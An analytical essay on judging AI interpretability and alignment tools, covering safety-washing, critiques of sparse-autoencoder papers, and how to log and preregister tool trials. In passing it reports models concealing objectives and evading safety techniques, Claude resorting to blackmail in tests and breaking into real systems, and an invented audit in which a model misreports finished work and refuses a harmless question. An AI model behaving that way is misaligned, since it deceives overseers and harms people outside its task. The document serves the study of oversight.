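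Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors in its filing to go public that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". It also warned that misaligned models could undermine its safety research, because models increasingly carry out that research. Both statements are directly relevant to how far anyone should trust the company's tools.

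It is hard to say how much credit Anthropic deserves for this candour. Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose the risks, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* explains, and a company that leaves one out may face lawsuits later. Anthropic devoted more than 90 pages to risks, which Nolan thought might be the wildest risk disclosures a company going public had ever made. But Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the company, concludes from a close reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal business.

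Admitting failures can also be good for business. A company that discloses small ones may be more believable when it reports successes, and customers who rely on a model want to know its weaknesses. But disclosure can hurt the company. When Anthropic reported that Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests, some observers felt the press punished the company for publishing what others kept quiet.

So self-interest could explain a boast, an admission or silence. No publication could contradict a theory that attributes all three to self-interest. The theory becomes testable only when it predicts something specific, for instance that a company takes longer to publish bad news about its own model than about a rival's.

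### What would show an effect

The most direct test would compare a company's internal records with its publications. An outsider would need a list of every investigation in which staff used a tool on a production model during a set period, such as a year, with the results recorded before anyone decided what to publish. The outsider could calculate *s* and *f* from this list. To separate the effect of commercial incentives from that of general publishing habits, they would need the same figures for researchers who use similar tools on open models and have nothing to sell. The two groups would have to work on comparable problems, since uninformative runs are more common on some problems than on others.

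Google DeepMind's stricter publication rules allow another test. If the rules protect Gemini, unfavourable papers about Gemini should have become rarer or slower to appear after the change, compared with unfavourable papers about other companies' models. The comparison would largely control for a general decline in publishing, which would affect both groups. There might be too few papers for a firm answer, and records of rejected drafts would not include papers that researchers never drafted because they expected a refusal.

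Counting the qualifications in the researchers' first draft, the published paper and the announcement, then finding out who removed any and why, would show whether managers or publicity staff alter the message. If the researchers left the qualifications out of the first draft, pressure from management would be a less likely explanation, although people can learn in advance what their employer wants to hear.

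Anthropic's share offering is hard to use as a test of these incentives. The company's stake in its reputation rose sharply in the autumn of 2026, but the rules for companies going public also restrict what they may say, and Anthropic cited those rules when it declined to comment to the L.A. Times. A change in its announcements during those months could come from its lawyers and have little to do with its tools.

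Outsiders can't do most of this without the company's help. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators, presumably outside assessors who work within the company. These evaluators could ask for the list of investigations, if the company keeps one and lets them publish their findings.

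## When the charge of safety-washing is fair

Critics sometimes accuse a company of safety-washing when they think it is showing off a tool. People use the word in two senses, and a critic who doesn't say which one they mean can easily allege more than the evidence shows.

### From hotel towels to benchmarks

The term "safety-washing" is modeled on "greenwashing", which means making a product look better for the environment than it is. Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the environment's sake, which also cut the hotels' laundry bills. *Beware safety-washing*, a forum post online by early 2023, defines safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when this isn't true. One of its examples is a company that features its safety team in the media but gives it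 little power. According to the post, a company that gets credit for safety without doing the work has less reason to do it.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used the word more narrowly, to mean a company presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. They combined each of 26 chat models' results on twelve tests of ability into a single capabilities score. These scores captured about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capabilities score.

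About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, had an 81% correlation with capability, so a company could raise its "truthfulness" score just by training a larger model. On other benchmarks, more capable models were more sycophantic (a −67% correlation between capability and safety score) and somewhat easier to jailbreak with human-written prompts (−31%). These figures are for models from 2024 and earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommend checking the correlations again as training methods change.

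Ren and colleagues did not study transparency tools, which had no established benchmarks at the time. Their narrow sense of safety-washing can still apply to such a tool if it gets credit for progress that came from a better model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that auditing agents with an NLA win a game 15% of the time one year and 40% the next. If agents without the NLA improved from 3% to 28%, the tool added 12 points in both years, and the whole improvement came from stronger agents. A company that reported only the rise from 15% to 40% would be safety-washing in this sense.

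Most complaints about success stories concern safety-washing in the broader sense, that the work appears to contribute more to safety than it does. This can happen even at a company where everybody cares about safety. To judge it, a reader has to compare the claim with the evidence, which is much easier than working out a company's priorities.

### Casper's ten predictions

The best-known accusation of this kind concerns SAEs. On May 5, 2024, Stephen Casper, who had co-written the 2022 survey that called cherry-picking pervasive, published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper. That paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), came out on May 21. It described SAEs with up to 34 million features, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then a production model. Some features represented the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code, deception, and biological weapons.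 Setting the bridge feature to ten times its usual maximum made the model describe itself as the bridge.

Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, scored the paper the same day. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a prediction market, gives the predictions in full. In shortened form they were:

| Prediction | Probability | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| People look at the texts that activate a feature and judge whether they make sense together | 99% | Yes |
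| Turning hand-picked features up or down changes the model's behaviour | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked example shows that SAEs could do some useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| The SAE helps to find and fix a harmful behaviour that appeared in its training data | 25% | No |
| Fine-tuning through the SAE beats standard low-cost fine-tuning | 20% | No |
| Running the model through the SAE removes abilities that nobody had foreseen | 20% | No |
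| The SAE's errors reveal unusual inputs, such as jailbreaks | 15% | No |
| The team trains the model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No |
| The SAE helps to find and fix a fault that did not appear in its training data | 5% | No |
| The team makes edits that it did not choose by looking at the features | 5% | No |

Casper gave the paper 1 − *p* points for each thing it did and −*p* for each thing it didn't do, where *p* was his probability that it would. The score was therefore the number of things it did minus the number he expected, or 3 − 3.74 = −0.74. He concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations.

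A shortfall of 0.74 is small. If the ten outcomes were independent, Casper's probabilities implied a one-in-three chance that none of the last seven would happen, so the score adds little to his criticism. The content of those seven predictions matters more, because most of them required an SAE to do a practical job at least as well as some other method, and the paper didn't show that.

Traders in the market bet on whether at least eight of the ten predictions would come true by May 26, 2025, on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. The market's creator resolved it as "no" after inviting traders to argue otherwise. Only 18 people had traded, so a success could have gone unnoticed, but five more predictions had to come true beyond the three that already had.

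### The complaints, checked against the paper

Casper praised the paper's "brilliant experiments and interesting insights", but his main complaint was that Anthropic kept presenting hand-picked demonstrations instead of testing its tools against other methods on practical tasks. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the first four features they examined because these were easy to interpret, and that the four are not representative. They also tested 100 features and 100 of the model's own neurons, both drawn at random. Another Claude model explained each one and used the explanation to predict where that feature or neuron would be active. On average, the predictions were significantly more accurate for the features, so the claim that SAE features are interpretable doesn't depend on the hand-picked ones.

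The complaint about baselines was stronger. The paper includes a small comparison with linear probes, which the team built from the same few examples it had used to find certain features. The team could not interpret any of the probes, and most failed to steer the model as expected. But the team chose what to compare after finding the features with the SAE, and a probe normally learns from far more examples. Templeton and colleagues themselves write that "it remains to be seen whether this is a compelling advantage in practice".

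One commenter asked Casper whether the steering experiments counted as a practical task. Casper replied that a proper test would fix a list of edits in advance, perhaps from an earlier paper on model editing, and compare the SAE with fine-tuning and other existing methods. He admitted that a fair comparison would be hard, because an SAE needs a lot of computing power before the first edit.

Another commenter, Aaron Scher, raised a problem that matters more for safety. Templeton and colleagues had measured how often a concept was present when its feature was active, but had much more trouble measuring how often the feature was active when the concept was present. Scher looked at a feature for dangerous AI and found texts that were clearly about dangerous AI but activated the feature only weakly. A monitor that raised an alarm only at high activations would miss these texts. Scher admitted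 picking the example by hand, so it shows that such misses occur but not how often.

Casper also objected to broad claims, such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", and to the omission of earlier work on interpretability illusions, in which a unit seems to stand for a concept but doesn't. He wrote that peer review would normally catch such problems, but that Anthropic did not take part in it. The company and its staff promoted each new paper heavily, and a New York Times article appeared alongside this one. He acknowledged that the article included helpful criticism. He ended by asking how far the team's agenda was "better explained" by practical safety work and how far by safety-washing to win points with the media and governments.

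### The letter that said the problem was solved

Casper's most serious example of harm was a policy document. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote to the American president in 2023 and later to the British Parliament. The firm wrote that advocates of safety rules often call AI models black boxes, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". According to the Press Herald, leaders of the AI companies Replit and Mistral signed the letter to the president.

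Nobody had resolved it, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said publicly that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false. A commenter on Casper's post reported that a partner at the firm and one of the letter's signatories had both since admitted as much.

Casper thought Anthropic's publicity seemed to have contributed to the investors' mistake. Cody Rushing replied that the mistake was the investors' own, because Anthropic's researchers had said clearly that much remained to be done. The SAE paper, for instance, says the team had no principled way to tell whether its method was capturing what the team cared about. Nanda agreed with Rushing and accused the investors of lying to governments. But Rushing also quoted Chris Olah of Anthropic telling the New York Times that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". Olah mentioned challenges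 in the same sentence, but a reader could easily forget them and remember only the quoted part.

Casper called these replies basically fair. He still asked where the public's misconception came from, and expected claims like the one about interpretable features to contribute to it. That sentence can't have misled the investors, because it appeared in May 2024 and they had written to the president in 2023. Anthropic had published an earlier SAE paper, on a tiny one-layer model, in autumn 2023, but nobody in the exchange showed that the investors had relied on it.

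A developer can't be responsible for every false use of its work. Still, one commenter thought it reasonable to ask researchers to write with hostile readers in mind, even though this takes effort. For a tool, that could mean putting its main limitation in the same sentence as its main result, so that it's harder to quote the result without the limitation.

### Other replies

Chris Leong defended the paper on different grounds. He thought it was important to know how well such methods work on larger models, since people could have argued beforehand that they would work either better or worse. He said independent researchers could run some of the other experiments, but not the one on scale. He also thought that eye-catching results help build enthusiasm for the field. He would be more inclined to agree with Casper, he said, if Anthropic made no significant progress within a year on evaluating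 how robust its approach was.

The argument about scale is good. The paper's aim was to test whether the method would work on a large model, and the result was useful. The argument about enthusiasm is weaker. Ryan Greenblatt found the work useful, but thought that others systematically overrated this team's papers and that the team could do something about it. Interpretability is supposed to catch subtle and dangerous faults, so overconfidence in it could do more harm than overconfidence in most research. Striking results also draw new researchers to the kind of work that produces them, which may not be the work most needed.

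### Baselines since 2025

Anthropic at least partly met Leong's condition, about two months early. In March 2025 it reported the auditing game in which a plain text search matched one of the SAE's successes. Later that month, Nanda (2025) discussed the declining enthusiasm for SAEs and the findings that had challenged their practical value in *White-box Methods for AI Control*. The later comparisons, including Google DeepMind's with linear probes, AuditBench and CHIVE, are the kind Casper had asked for. In most of them, the simpler method did at least as well.

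*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these results with the successes. It argues that SAEs may be less effective for acting on concepts researchers already know, such as harmful requests, but are powerful for discovering concepts nobody has thought of. This is plausible and fits the results that existed in June 2025. But a distinction drawn to fit old results should also predict new ones, and so far its record is mixed. In AuditBench, agents have to discover a behaviour that nobody has described to them, and SAEs helped little, though perhaps the agents used them badly.

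Developers have done much better at providing baselines in research papers than in the stories most people read. The comparison of an SAE with text search came almost ten months after *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The delay was shorter for NLAs. The May 2026 paper compared auditing agents with and without the tool, and the CHIVE test followed in August. But most case studies in system cards still have no such comparison.

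### A graded test

Casper's question about what best explains a research agenda is hard for outsiders to answer. It is easier to ask what a publisher claimed, what the claim rests on and what the publisher knew at the time. The answers place a success story in one of four grades.

| What the publisher did | Evidence needed | Is the charge fair? |
|---|---|---|
| Showed an example and said how the team chose it | A statement of the choice where readers of that document will see it | No |
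| Showed an example without saying how the team chose it | No rule or total in the document or anything it refers readers to | Not yet, but readers should ask |
| Made a general claim that rests on chosen examples | A sentence about what the tool does in general, with no random sample, full count or test behind it | Yes, about that claim |
| Kept up a claim after learning of contrary results | Dates that show the publisher knew of the results, then repeated the claim without mentioning them | Yes, about the publisher |

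The exaggeration also has to concern safety. Overstating how abstract a model's features are may be poor science, but it is safety-washing only when somebody presents the finding as progress towards safe models.

Each document needs its own grade because each has different readers. A paper can explain how its examples were selected while the announcement for customers presents one of them as typical. The paper's explanation doesn't excuse the announcement if few of its readers will open the paper.

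When a paper doesn't say how it chose an example, this is usually an omission that one email could clear up. If the team replies that the example was one of three tries, the example becomes more convincing. If the team refuses to say, readers learn little more about the tool but have good reason to give the example less weight.

The most serious grade of the charge needs the most evidence. The omitted result must contradict the claim itself. Google DeepMind's disappointing result with harmful requests would count against a claim that SAEs generally detect such requests better than simpler methods, but it doesn't contradict the statement that an SAE found a feature for deception. Critics must also prove that the publisher knew of the result, which is easiest when the publisher released it. Anthropic published the CHIVE result in August 2026. If it now announced that NLAs reliably reveal the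 causes of a model's behaviour and didn't mention that result, the charge would be fair.

A publisher can avoid this grade of the charge by making vague claims. Hardly any result could contradict the claim that a tool "can be useful", so it would be very hard to show that a publisher had maintained it despite the evidence. Such a claim also gives readers little reason to trust the tool. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee et al., 2026) argues that interpretability methods must produce claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

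None of the grades requires proof of intent. Some researchers hear "safety-washing" as a personal attack and think critics should first rule out honest error. Others reply that most safety-washing involves no conscious plan, because people easily come to believe what suits their employer. Ren and colleagues write that conceptual confusion about safety lets people present capability gains as safety gains "intentionally or not". Either way, a reader who trusts a tool too much is equally misled. Even a claim repeated after contrary results can come from carelessness, for instance if publicity staff reuse a paragraph without knowing about their colleagues' later findings.

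Intent matters when deciding whether to punish someone and predicting whether a correction will be enough. Both require evidence of intent, such as internal messages, which outsiders rarely have. A critic without such evidence can still say that a claim goes beyond its support, but should normally make no claim about intent.

### Two cases

Different parts of *Scaling Monosemanticity* fall into different grades. The paper states clearly how the team chose its first four features. Its general claim that "The resulting features are highly abstract" rests mainly on chosen examples, though that claim is about the features and not about safety. The paper is cautious about safety, and warns readers not to infer much from the existence of a feature for lying, because a model can represent lies without telling any.

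The paper's most direct claim to be useful for safety comes from one prompt. Templeton and colleagues asked the model to forget a word, which it cannot do, and the model claimed to have forgotten it. When they turned up a feature for inner conflict, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. A feature for honesty also worked. They say they chose a prompt that reliably produced the false answer. They don't say whether an instruction to be honest would have worked as well, or how many other features they tried, so some of the selection behind this result is unstated.

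Nothing in the paper reaches the most serious grade. Casper wrote that members of the team knew of the demand for practical tests, but that doesn't show they knew of results that contradicted their claims, and the main negative results came in 2025. The charge of safety-washing was therefore mostly unfair to the paper, although Casper was right that it lacked serious baselines. The charge may have been fairer to the publicity. Casper described posts by employees that always announced groundbreaking progress, but he chose not to link to any individual's posts, so that part of the charge is hard to check.

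There is little basis for accusing Anthropic of safety-washing in its 2025 auditing game. The company knew the right answer in advance, reported all four teams' results, and published the text search that undercut its SAE's most impressive success. It used only one model, which it had built itself, but made no claim that needed broader evidence.

Amodei's essay uses the same game as an example but leaves out the failed team and the text search, without disclosing the selection. This doesn't belong in the most serious grade, because the search result doesn't contradict Amodei's statement that some teams used the tools productively, though it would contradict a claim that they could not have won without them. One more sentence, about the text search, would have let readers distinguish these two claims.

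## How to report a trial of an alignment tool

Much of what readers need to judge a success story is easy to record during an audit but nearly impossible to reconstruct later. Few people remember how many transcripts they ran through a tool three months ago, or what they thought was causing the model's behavior before they saw the tool's output. These records matter more now that developers use the tools on real incidents. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has put significant effort into investigating such incidents, and that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

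A team that wants outsiders to be able to judge its tool could take these steps, in this order:

1. Log every use of the tool before reading its output.
2. Write down the best explanation that the transcript alone suggests.
3. Record whether the tool's output changed that explanation.
4. Check a random share of the unremarkable readings as well as the striking ones.
5. Publish the totals, the selection rule and a random sample beside the chosen examples.

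### Before anyone reads the output

A log entry needs the incident, the reason for investigating it, and the settings, such as the layer and the tokens. If staff make the entry before they see the output, readers will know the number of tries, including the disappointing ones. The program that runs the tool can fill in everything except the reason, so an entry takes about a minute. An investigator could still cheat by trying ten layers and logging only the one that worked, so the program should log each setting as a separate try. Nobody should have an unlogged copy of the tool, because they could use it to experiment privately.

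Even honest teams can overlook relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. The scan found three cases but left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Staff noticed the omission only while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The first scan missed a case even though Anthropic had strong reasons to be thorough, so a team that lists its uses of a tool from memory will probably miss some too.

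Next, before seeing the tool's explanation, the investigator reads the transcript and writes down the most likely cause, how confident they are, and a check that would show whether they are right. Once people have read an explanation, they find it hard to say whether they would have thought of it themselves, so the tool may get credit for information that was already in the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that future investigations state which information was visible in the transcript and which came only from the tool. This step might take 15 minutes per incident, much of it spent on reading the investigator would do anyway.

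The easiest way to abuse this step is to write a weak explanation, such as "the model got confused", that almost any reading will improve on. A team can guard against this by also asking a strong language model for its five best explanations and keeping the list.

### After reading the output

The investigator then writes the explanation again. Comparing the two notes shows which readings corrected a mistake and which repeated what the investigator already believed. It also shows when the tool replaced a right explanation with a wrong one, which hardly anyone would otherwise report. Writing the second note takes a minute or two, but finding out which note was right can take much longer.

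A team could exaggerate the tool's contribution by counting a slight change of wording as a new explanation. To prevent this, a colleague who doesn't know which note came first can judge both notes against the result of the check. Karvonen and colleagues took similar precautions in their CHIVE experiments. They fixed the question that defined each behaviour before running any experiments on it, and they did not tell the model that described each edit what effect the edit had.

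If an investigator changes their explanation of an incident after using the tool, that doesn't prove the tool helped, because another half hour with the transcript might have changed it too. To measure uplift, a team could toss a coin for each incident and give the investigator either the tool or the same amount of extra time without it.

Checking unremarkable readings takes more work than any other step, and teams are likely to skip it, but without it they can't estimate how often the tool misses a cause. Once investigators have labelled every reading as striking or unremarkable, a program should pick some of the unremarkable ones at random, and somebody should then investigate those incidents by other means. Automated prompt edits like CHIVE's are quick but find only causes that lie in the prompt, while a search of the training data can take weeks.

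A team could evade this step by checking the random cases half-heartedly and reporting that the tool had missed nothing. This is harder if the team gives both kinds of check the same time limit and publishes the hours spent. The team also has to label the readings before checking them, or it could relabel a striking reading as unremarkable once it turned out to be wrong.

### What to publish

Hand-picked examples do little harm when readers can compare them with ordinary ones. The CHIVE release is worth copying in this respect. Karvonen and colleagues present four behaviours that they describe as hand-picked. In one, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt included the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". They provide the full records of these four investigations along with those of 20 chosen at random, so readers can see how much less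 striking a typical case is.

They also report how many cases remained after each stage of filtering. For the model Gemma-3-27B, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims about the effects of edits. The first quality filter and the balancing of true and false claims left 1,637, and the other two filters reduced these to 1,433 and then 1,294. The team released the unfiltered claims and the filter code, so readers can drop any filter they distrust.

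The counts do not include the number of investigations that the judge model scored below 8 out of 10, where many of CHIVE's failures to explain a behaviour would appear. A random sample can still mislead if the team filtered the cases before drawing it, so the team should say what it removed. The team could also keep redrawing the sample until it looked good. Letting an outsider supply the random seed, the number that determines which cases the program picks, prevents this.

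CHIVE studied open models, but developers can publish totals for production models too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope and affected real people and organisations. It examines one transcript in depth and covers the other eight in a separate chapter. The count of nine in 43 shows how often the model misbehaved, but to judge a tool, readers would need to know how many times it was used to try to explain the misbehaviour and how many of those attempts succeeded.

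Publishing all this takes perhaps a day or two of writing, plus time to remove confidential details. For many teams, the larger drawback will be that their best example looks less impressive.

### A log for 40 incidents

Suppose a team audits a model for three weeks before its release, and staff flag 40 incidents of odd behaviour. The team runs its tool on all of them, having fixed the layer and the rule for choosing tokens beforehand. (The audit and all its numbers are invented.) Three of the entries might look like this:

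| Incident | Explanation from the transcript | Tool's reading | Explanation afterwards | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7: Stopped deleting old files halfway and reported that it had finished | It miscounted the files | Striking: running out of allowed commands | It was saving commands because of a stated limit | Raising the limit stopped the behaviour, so the reading was right |
| 17: Reported that tests had passed when the test program had timed out | The timeout message looks like a success message | Striking: hurrying to meet a deadline | It was rushing | Removing the deadline changed nothing, but rewording the message did, so the reading was wrong |
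| 31: Refused a harmless chemistry question | One word in the question sounds dangerous | Unremarkable: chemistry, a cautious reply | Unchanged | Random check: replacing the word changed nothing, and staff found faulty refusals in the training data |

At the end of the audit, the team adds up all 40 entries:

| Tool's reading | What the check found | Incidents | Explanations the tool changed |
|---|---|---|---|
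| Striking | The reading was right | 5 | 2, both from wrong to right |
| Striking | The reading was wrong | 3 | 1, from right to wrong |
| Striking | No check was possible | 1 | 1 |
| Unremarkable, in the random sample | The explanation from the transcript was right | 5 | 0 |
| Unremarkable, in the random sample | A cause that neither the investigator nor the tool had suggested | 2 | 0 |
| Unremarkable, in the random sample | No cause found | 2 | 0 |
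| Unremarkable, not in the sample | Not checked | 18 | 0 |
| None, because staff abandoned the run | Not checked | 4 | 0 |
| Total | | 40 | 4 |

Five of the eight striking readings that the team could check were right, but in three of those five the investigator had already written down the same cause. The tool missed a cause in two of the nine randomly sampled incidents with unremarkable readings, which suggests that it missed one in about 6 of all 27 such incidents. With so few checks, the true number could plausibly be from 2 to 14.

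The team could honestly publish these three sentences:

> We tried the tool on all 40 incidents that staff flagged and abandoned four runs. Five of its nine striking readings were right, three were wrong, and we could not check one. The tool led us to correct a wrong explanation twice and to replace a right explanation with a wrong one once. We also investigated nine randomly chosen incidents from the 27 with unremarkable readings, and in two of them the tool had missed the cause.

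The team could instead have published incident 7 alone and written that the tool revealed why the model stopped deleting files. That would be true, but it would hide how rarely the tool had corrected an explanation, which was in two of 40 incidents.

### Registering a trial in advance

Outsiders also need some assurance that the team didn't change its rules after seeing the results. Scientists in other fields provide this through preregistration, publicly posting their hypotheses and methods before they collect data. A registered report goes further. As an editorial in *Neurobiology of Language* explains, researchers submit only an introduction and detailed methods, experts review these, and the journal promises to publish the results however they turn out.

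Registered reports contain far more negative results than ordinary papers. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Publication bias may not explain the whole gap, because researchers chose which format to use and some may have saved their riskier ideas for registered reports. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites another count, in which 60% of registered reports had null results, five times the rate in regular articles.

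Preregistration without a promise of publication seems to do much less. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered. The average share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. They counted every hypothesis in a paper, while Scheel and colleagues counted only the first, so the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable. But they expected ordinary preregistration to have a smaller effect, because it doesn't stop an editor from rejecting a paper for its results.

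Researchers don't always follow their preregistered plans. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* compares 459 preregistrations with the articles that followed. More than half of the studies omitted a registered hypothesis, and more than half added an unregistered one. Outsiders can at least discover these changes by comparing the preregistration with the article.

The developer of an alignment tool is usually the organisation most able to block publication of a trial. If the developer registers a trial but keeps the right to withhold the results, the evidence from psychology gives little reason to expect it to publish negative results more often. It would do better to promise before the trial to release the totals by a fixed date.

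In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher considered a public registry for AI safety experiments, ideally linked to a journal that would guarantee publication. Scher concluded that the idea probably wasn't worth it, because good reviewers may have better uses for their time, much of the work is private, and a failure is weak evidence about a method if the people who tried it were incompetent. Scher made two less demanding suggestions: well-known researchers should speak up for negative results, and funders should offer small grants for writing them up. The grants look especially suitable for tool trials, since a team that has kept a log needs little more than time to turn it into a report.

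### Journals and outside reviewers

The new Alignment Journal could also publish such trials, though its current policy mostly rules them out. It began by inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. Its editors want more negative results, including refutations of published work, but they reject without review any interpretability paper that reports what researchers found in a model "without a formal claim about what such findings can establish". They also want each paper's main claim to remain significant whatever model or dataset the researchers used.

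A plain report of the invented audit would therefore probably be rejected. A paper on how many random checks a team needs to put a limit on a tool's miss rate, with the audit as its example, might be accepted. Some of the journal's other rules would suit tool trials. Serious caveats have to be prominent, for instance in the abstract, and the reviewers' summary should warn readers if the authors have not shared the code or data needed to reproduce the work.

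The journal is unlikely to offer registered reports soon. Jess Riedel, one of its managing editors, thought them a low priority because the foundational work it is meant to publish seemed less vulnerable to publication bias than experimental psychology. Riedel agreed that selective reporting was a problem, but argued that only compulsory preregistration would stop it and that authors could avoid this by publishing elsewhere. Riedel also thought compulsory preregistration too cumbersome for most exploratory science, and feasible only for cases such as late-stage medical trials or a big disputed question that needs a decisive experiment. One such question is arguably whether a widely advertised tool helps auditors more than reading transcripts carefully does.

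For production models, outside reviewers who can read internal logs could do more than journal reviewers, who normally see only what the authors submit. Developers have recently accepted this kind of review for serious incidents. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that OpenAI has published METR's independent review of OpenAI's own incident. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate four break-ins by Claude. Preparing for METR had already led Anthropic to find the fourth, so a review can improve a company's records before the reviewers reach any conclusions.

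A reviewer of a tool trial could compare the team's log with the computer's record of when the tool ran, draw the random sample, and read the entries that the company can't publish. The agreement should let the reviewer publish the totals without the company's approval. Otherwise the company could still withhold a disappointing result.

### Objections

Investigators often can't fully plan exploratory work because they don't know what they are looking for until they find it. This is a good objection to registering every hypothesis. But they can still keep the log, write the two notes and publish the totals without a plan, because these record what people did. Random checks need only a rule for drawing the sample. A team could explore freely on the first incidents, log everything, and then freeze its settings and register a trial on the remaining incidents.

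Researchers can also include unexpected findings in a registered report, and their colleagues don't seem to find these reports dull. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared registered reports with ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as more rigorous and found no difference in novelty or creativity.

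Another objection is that record-keeping slows an audit when a release date is close. In the invented audit, the log and notes take a quarter of an hour per incident, or ten hours in total, spread over three weeks and several people. The nine random checks are a more serious burden, at half a day each, or four and a half working days. If the release can't be delayed, the team can do these checks afterwards, provided that it draws the sample before the release and keeps the transcripts and that version of the model. The results would come too late to affect the release, but the team could still use them to judge how far to trust the tool in the next audit. Investigators can't postpone writing their explanation from the transcript, because it would no longer be independent once they had read the tool's output.

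Confidentiality mainly affects the random sample. Transcripts may contain private conversations, training data or working attacks on computer systems, and Scher worried that conspicuous gaps in a public registry could point novices towards dangerous research. A team may therefore need to withhold some entries, but it can still publish the totals and the selection rule, which reveal very little. It should leave the gaps in the sample, because replacing confidential entries with harmless ones would make the sample no longer random. It should also state how many entries it withheld and how those checks turned out, and show the originals to an outside reviewer. The team in the invented audit could withhold all nine transcripts from its random sample and still report that the tool had missed two causes.
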